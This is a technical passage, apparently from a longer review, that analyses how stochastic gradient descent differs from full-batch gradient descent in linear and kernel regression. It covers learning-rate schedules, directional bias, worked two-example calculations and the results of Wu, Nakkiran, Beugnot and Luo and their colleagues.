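where gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps and s is the time at which the noise entered. The reasoning is close to that of Zou and colleagues: the random process is centred on gradient flow, and for a convex loss, scatter around the centre can only raise the average error. The result holds even if the new data come from a different distribution, as long as the error is a convex function of the weights.

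The extra error from SGD's noise is often small. It vanishes in the long run if the model can fit the training data exactly, or if the step size falls to zero while the sum of the step sizes grows without bound. Otherwise, at a constant step size, it is proportional to the step size times the remaining training error.

SGD's computational advantage can be much larger. For a power-law spectrum, the largest stable step sizes of SGD and gradient descent differ only by a constant factor, so a step of SGD can go about as far as a step of gradient descent while computing the gradient of one example instead of N. With λ_i = 1/i² and 10,000 examples, the step sizes in one pass of SGD at the stability limit add up to about 6,000. One step of gradient descent computes the same number of gradients, but its step size is at most about 2.

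Momentum, which adds part of the previous step to the current one, narrows the gap. Paquette and colleagues compare SGD with gradient descent with momentum through the ratio

tr Ĥ / (N √(λ̂_max λ̂_min)),

where λ̂_max and λ̂_min are the largest and smallest nonzero eigenvalues of Ĥ. When it is below 1, SGD needs fewer passes to converge. Common image datasets mostly favour SGD, because a few of their eigenvalues are very large, while tightly packed spectra favour momentum. Even then, SGD was ahead early in the run in their simulations. The ratio at the start of training also correctly predicted the faster method for a two-layer network on 500 images, in one case favouring each method.

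The results on hard targets fit this explanation. Multi-pass SGD reaches a lower error than one-pass SGD because it can optimise for longer, and it matches the error of gradient descent with far fewer gradient evaluations. In these problems, both SGD and gradient descent get their implicit regularisation from stopping before they have learned the weak directions.

The strong-direction problem is an exception to the claim that SGD's only advantage is speed, because gradient descent with a stable, non-oscillating step size cannot match SGD there with any amount of computation. The theorem of Paquette and colleagues doesn't cover this case, since the advantage depends on using each example only once. SGD does better because it avoids the hidden penalty that gradient descent cannot remove, not because it regularises more.

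Better conditioning also makes experiments hard to interpret. When training time is limited, SGD may reach a lower test error than gradient descent simply because it has converged further. Comparing the methods at equal training loss removes that advantage, but the remaining errors can still lie in different directions.

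## A large step size followed by a small one on a fixed training set

Two runs with the same training loss can perform differently on new data if their remaining errors lie in different directions. In *Direction Matters*, Wu and colleagues show that the learning-rate schedule can determine the direction of the remaining error. They run SGD for many passes over a fixed training set, first with a step size so large that SGD overshoots on some examples, and then with a small one.

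They use squared error without the factor of ½ and keep the 2 that comes from differentiating it, so the update is

w ← w + 2η (y − ⟨w, x⟩) x.

Their step size η is therefore half the γ of the earlier sections.

### Two examples and two step sizes

The training set has two examples, x_1 = (2, 0) and x_2 = (0, 1), and both labels are zero. The only exact fit is w = 0, so w is also the error in the weights. The training matrix, the sum of x xᵀ over the examples, has eigenvalues 4 and 1, which are the squared lengths of x_1 and x_2. We call the direction of x_1 the long direction and the direction of x_2 the short direction.

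In each epoch, SGD uses each example once, and the order doesn't matter because the examples are perpendicular. Along an example of squared length s, one epoch of SGD with step size η multiplies the error by 1 − 2ηs. Gradient descent takes one step per epoch, which multiplies the error by 1 − ηs. The large step size is 0.275 and the small one is 0.025.

| Factor per epoch | Long, η = 0.275 | Short, η = 0.275 | Long, η = 0.025 | Short, η = 0.025 |
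|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | −1.2 | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Gradient descent | −0.1 | 0.725 | 0.9 | 0.975 |

At the large step size, SGD overshoots so far along the long direction that the error changes sign and grows by a fifth in every epoch, while the error along the short direction more than halves. Gradient descent reduces both errors, and it reduces the one along the long direction much faster. The next table shows the size of each error when both methods start at (0.6, 0.6).

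| Run | Error, long direction | Error, short direction | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD after 10 large epochs | 3.7 | 0.0002 | 28 |
| SGD after 20 more small epochs | 0.043 | 0.00007 | 0.0037 |
| Gradient descent after 10 large epochs | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.024 | 0.0003 |
| Gradient descent after 20 more small epochs | 7 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0145 | 0.0001 |
| SGD after 30 small epochs only | 0.0007 | 0.13 | 0.008 |

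After the two phases, SGD's error along the long direction is nearly 600 times its error along the short one. Gradient descent has almost all its error along the short direction, and so does SGD if it uses the small step size throughout.

In the second phase, SGD's error along the long direction shrinks faster than its error along the short direction. After 57 epochs with the small step size, the two are equal, at about 0.00001. From then on the error along the short direction is larger, so the effect depends on stopping before that point.

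The large step size has to lie between 0.25 and 0.4. Below 0.25, SGD's error along the long direction shrinks instead of growing. Above 0.4, gradient descent is also slower along the long direction than along the short one.

### Why the direction matters at equal training loss

With N examples, the training loss is (1/N) Σ s_i e_i², where e_i is the error along the direction with eigenvalue s_i. If the loss is α and the whole error lies along one direction with eigenvalue s, the squared length of the error is Nα/s, so at a given training loss the error is shorter when s is larger.

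In the two-example problem, SGD needs eight more epochs at the small step size to reach gradient descent's training loss of 0.0001. The squared length of its parameter error is then 0.00005, compared with 0.0002 for gradient descent. If new examples are equally likely to point in any direction, excess risk is proportional to this squared length, so SGD's excess risk is a quarter of gradient descent's.

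This depends on the population. If new examples had the same covariance as the training examples, equal training loss would mean equal excess risk. If they were even more stretched along the long direction than the training examples, SGD's solution would be worse.

*Learning Rate Annealing Can Provably Help Generalization, Even for Convex Problems* (Nakkiran, 2020) gives a general rule for cases where the population and sample covariances have the same eigenvectors. If the error lies along one of these eigenvectors, the excess risk is the training loss times the population eigenvalue divided by the sample eigenvalue. For a given training loss, the excess risk is therefore lowest when the remaining error lies in the directions that the sample over-represents by the largest factor.

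Nakkiran's own example uses gradient descent alone. Each feature vector is (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, the labels have no noise, and the training set has three examples. With probability 3/4, exactly two examples have the same feature vector. The training loss then gives the repeated coordinate a weight of 2/3 and the other 1/3, whereas the population loss gives each a weight of 1/2.

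Training with very small steps throughout fits the repeated coordinate first. If training stops at a small loss α, almost all the error is on the other coordinate, and the excess risk is about 1.5α. A first phase with a step size of 1.5 multiplies the error on the repeated coordinate by −1 and the error on the other by 0. The second phase, with very small steps, only has to fit the repeated coordinate. At the same training loss, the excess risk is then 0.75α. With probability 1/4, all three examples are equal and both schedules give the same result.

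### The general theorems

Wu and colleagues prove that SGD behaves in the same way with N examples in d dimensions. They assume the following.

- Each feature vector has a random length of at most 1 and a direction drawn uniformly from the sphere. The population is therefore isotropic: all its eigenvalues are equal.
- The number of dimensions is at least a high power of N, so the examples are nearly perpendicular.
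- The labels have no noise.
- The longest example is clearly longer than the second longest, and the shortest is clearly shorter than the second shortest.
- The starting point has some error on every example.

Let s_1 ≥ s_2 ≥ … ≥ s_N be the squared lengths of the examples, which are nearly the eigenvalues of the training matrix. With mini-batches of b examples, the first step size must lie roughly between b/s_1 and b/s_2, so that the error grows only along the longest example. The second step size must be below b/(2s_1). If each phase runs for a suitable number of epochs, the remaining error in the span of the examples lies almost entirely along the top eigenvector.

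Gradient descent with step sizes below about N/(2s_1) and SGD with a small step size throughout both end with their error along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. At equal training loss, the estimation error (the part of the excess risk that training can remove) of two-phase SGD is within a factor close to 1 of the lowest possible value, while that of the other two methods is at least about s_1/s_N times the lowest possible value.

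Training can remove very little of the excess risk in this model. SGD started at zero stays in the span of the N training examples, which in d dimensions contains on average a fraction N/d of any target's squared length. With 100 examples in 10,000 dimensions, 99 per cent of the initial excess risk remains under every schedule. The theorem requires a much smaller N/d, so the schedule has even less effect on the total excess risk.

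The window for the first step size is also narrow. If 100 examples have lengths spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the two largest squared lengths typically differ by about 1 per cent, and so do the two ends of the window. In a less demanding version of the theorem, the error can grow along the r longest examples, and the remaining error then lies in the span of the top r eigenvectors.

### Two claims about large eigenvalues

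When the step size is small enough that no direction overshoots, SGD learns large-eigenvalue directions first. If such a run is stopped early, most of its remaining error is along directions with eigenvalues below 1/T.

With a large first step size, SGD learns the small-eigenvalue directions first. It can fit the large-eigenvalue directions only after the step size falls, so most of the error left when training stops is in those directions. With a small step size throughout, SGD learns the large-eigenvalue directions first. In both cases, it learns a direction fastest when the factor that multiplies the error in that direction each epoch is closest to zero.

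The two claims also refer to different eigenvalues. In the earlier sections, the eigenvalues of the population covariance H determined what SGD learned in one pass. In the theorems of Wu and colleagues, the eigenvalues of H are all equal, so they don't determine which direction SGD learns first. The large eigenvalue is instead an eigenvalue of the sample covariance, and it is large only because one training example happens to have a larger norm than the others.

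One-pass SGD on Gaussian data cannot show the same effect, because its stability limit is below 1/λ_1 and the mean error therefore never overshoots.

### The same bias in gradient descent

Paquette and colleagues point out that SGD and full-batch gradient descent are the same algorithm when every example is a one-hot vector, with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. In the two-example problem, one SGD epoch with a step size of 0.275 has exactly the same result as one gradient descent step of 0.55, so randomness does not contribute to the directional bias. With N perpendicular examples, an SGD epoch matches a gradient descent step that is N times as large.

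Wu and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent would also leave its error along the large eigenvalues if its first step size were about N/s_1, but they object that this step size is too large to be numerically stable in practice. In their model, however, SGD's first phase is also unstable, because both methods start just above their own stability limits, which are about N/s_1 for gradient descent and b/s_1 for SGD.

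Beugnot, Mairal and Rudi (2022), in *On the Benefits of Large Learning Rates for Kernel Methods*, show that an unstable phase is unnecessary, using plain gradient descent with one constant step size just below the stability limit. In the two-example problem, that step size is between 0.4 and 0.5. At 0.48, the factors are −0.92 along the long direction and 0.52 along the short one, and after ten steps the errors are 0.26 and 0.0009 respectively.

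They criticise the earlier theorems for relying on isotropic data and nearly perpendicular examples, and make neither assumption. Instead, they measure the test error by a second quadratic function of the weights, which can differ from the training loss. Let κ_train and κ_test be the ratios of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the two functions. If a run with a large step size and a run with a small one both stop at the same suitable training loss, the test error of the first is at most

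34 κ_test/κ_train

times that of the second.

The bound guarantees an improvement only if κ_train is more than 34 times κ_test. With plenty of data and ordinary squared error, the training and test losses are nearly the same, so κ_train and κ_test don't differ that much. Beugnot and colleagues argue that a gap is common in classification. If a clear margin separates the classes, the classification error falls exponentially as the weight vector approaches the best one in Euclidean distance, and κ_test = 1 for that distance.

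The potential gain is largest when the useful range of step sizes is narrowest. If the largest eigenvalue is 1 and κ_train is 1,000, the step size must lie between 1.998 and 2. The number of steps can also be very large. Beugnot and colleagues do not necessarily recommend such step sizes for kernel regression.

They tested the prediction on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, using features from a convolutional kernel network and averaging ten runs. At a fixed training loss, test accuracy rose as the step size approached the stability limit. The advantage disappeared as the training loss fell, because the runs then approached the same solution regardless of step size.

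### Equal training loss and equal step counts

The directional-bias results compare the methods at equal training loss, so they are compatible with the proof by Zou and colleagues that gradient descent does better on average at equal step size and step count.

The two-example problem shows both results. After 10 epochs with the large step size and 28 with the small one, SGD has the same training loss as gradient descent had after 10 and 20, and half the error. But each SGD epoch contains two steps, so SGD has taken 76 steps. If gradient descent takes 76 steps with the same step sizes, its error is 0.0002, compared with 0.007 for SGD. Gradient descent computes twice as many example gradients in those steps.

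If SGD draws examples with replacement, as Zou and colleagues assume, a large step in the two-example problem either multiplies the error in the long direction by −1.2 or leaves it unchanged, with equal probability. The mean factor is −0.1, the same as for gradient descent. But the squared error grows by a factor of 1.22 on average, while gradient descent multiplies it by 0.01.

With noiseless labels, there is also no statistical reason to stop at a positive training loss, because all the runs converge to the same exact fit, which has the lowest excess risk in the span of the examples. The direction of the remaining error therefore matters only if training stops before convergence. Nakkiran argues that neural networks are in this situation, because training with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, never reaches the minimum.

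Wu and colleagues say their results extend easily to label noise that is independent of the features. But noise creates a new problem for the schedule. The exact fit contains noise of variance σ²/s along a direction with eigenvalue s, so it is noisiest in the directions with small eigenvalues. If a schedule fits these directions first, it loses the protection that early stopping with small steps would give.

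### Kernel regression

Kernel regression predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples, f(x) = Σ_i α_i K(x_i, x). The similarities between the training examples form the Gram matrix. *The Directional Bias Helps Stochastic Gradient Descent to Generalize in Kernel Regression* (Luo, Huo and Mei, 2022) extends the theorems to kernel regression.

The main condition is that every off-diagonal entry of the Gram matrix is much smaller than every diagonal entry. This replaces the assumption that the examples are nearly perpendicular. If K_11 and K_22 are the two largest diagonal entries, the first step size must lie roughly between 2/K_11² and 2/K_22². The error that remains in the weights α_i then lies close to the top eigenvector of the Gram matrix for SGD, while for gradient descent it lies close to the bottom eigenvector.

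At equal training loss, SGD's solution is closer to the true function in the kernel's norm. This norm also penalises roughness, so the theorem doesn't directly compare prediction errors on new data.

The theorem also does not cover the Gaussian and Laplace kernels, although Luo and colleagues list them among those that can satisfy the condition on the Gram matrix. For both kernels, the similarity of an example to itself is always 1, so all the diagonal entries of the matrix are equal and no step size lies in the required window.

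The paper's simulation used 10 training points, 5 test points and the kernel (⟨x, x′⟩ + 0.01)². SGD had a lower prediction error than gradient descent, even though gradient descent had a lower training loss. But the simulation doesn't test the mechanism in the theorem, because its large step size was only 0.1. The feature vectors have squared length at most 1, so the theorem's step-size window cannot start below about 1.9.

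### Tests on synthetic data and images

Wu and colleagues tested their theorems for linear regression on 100 examples in 10,000 dimensions, with lengths drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 1. Their two-phase SGD used a step size of 1.05 for 2,000 epochs, then 0.1 for another 1,000. To measure the direction of the remaining error, they computed its Rayleigh quotient, which is the average eigenvalue of the training matrix, weighted by the squared error along each eigenvector. The quotient reached its maximum for two-phase SGD and its minimum for gradient descent and for SGD with a small step size throughout.

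The effect thus appears well outside the theorem's conditions. For data like these, the proof would require tens of billions of dimensions, mostly because the two longest examples are so similar in length. At a step size of 1.05, the error would also typically grow along about five examples rather than one, though fastest along the longest.

They then trained a five-layer convolutional network on 2,000 images from FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, and tested it on 60,000 others. The step size was 0.01 for the first 2,500 iterations and 0.001 for the remaining 7,500. Luo and colleagues ran a similar test with a six-layer residual network, 1,500 training images and step sizes of 0.2 and 0.02. The table gives mean test accuracy in per cent.

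| Method | Wu and colleagues, 10 runs | Luo and colleagues, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, large then small | 82.5 | 83.2 |
| Gradient descent, large then small | 81.5 | 81.4 |
| SGD, small throughout | 81.8 | 81.9 |
| Gradient descent, small throughout | 81.6 | 79.5 |

Two-phase SGD had the highest mean accuracy in both tests. In the first, it beat each alternative by one percentage point or less, with p-values between 0.004 and 0.012. In the second, it was the best method in all 20 runs. Both groups tried other step sizes for gradient descent, and none matched the best SGD result.

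The accuracy difference is fairly convincing, but the evidence for the proposed cause is weaker. Both tests compare the methods after a fixed number of iterations, whereas the theorem compares them at equal training loss. In least squares, gradient descent should outperform SGD when both use the same step size and number of steps. In the second test, SGD also beat gradient descent by more than two points when both used the small step size, although the theorem predicts the same bias for both in that case.

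Both groups also found that two-phase SGD moved along higher-curvature directions than gradient descent in the networks. They measured the direction of the gradient because the true error of a network is unknown. In a quadratic problem, the gradient is the error multiplied by the curvature, so this measure gives extra weight to directions with large eigenvalues.

### Batch size and long plateaus

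Practitioners often follow the linear scaling rule, which increases the step size in proportion to the batch size. Wu and colleagues partly explain this rule by noting that the window for the first step size, from b/s_1 to b/s_2, is proportional to the batch size b. When the examples in a batch are nearly perpendicular, averaging their gradients divides the effect of each example by b, and a step size b times as large restores it.

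This reasoning doesn't fit the paper's network experiment well. In the linear model, gradient descent on 2,000 images should converge at step sizes up to about 80 times the limit for SGD with batches of 25. In the experiment, the limit was only about twice as large, since SGD stopped converging at a step size of around 0.08 and gradient descent at 0.16. The stability limit also grows with the batch size in ordinary one-pass SGD, so the scaling rule is not specific evidence for the directional bias.

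Practitioners also keep the step size large long after the training error has stopped improving. Wu and colleagues cite a well-known image-recognition experiment in which the error barely changed for about 100,000 iterations before the step size fell. They suggest that during such a plateau SGD is still fitting the small-eigenvalue directions, while the large-eigenvalue directions keep the loss high.

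In their linear model, however, the loss rises during this phase instead of staying flat. In the two-example problem, it soon grows by 44 per cent per epoch. After 100 epochs with the large step size, as in Wu and colleagues' setup, the error along the long direction would reach about 50 million. A flat loss requires a factor of exactly −1, as in Nakkiran's example.
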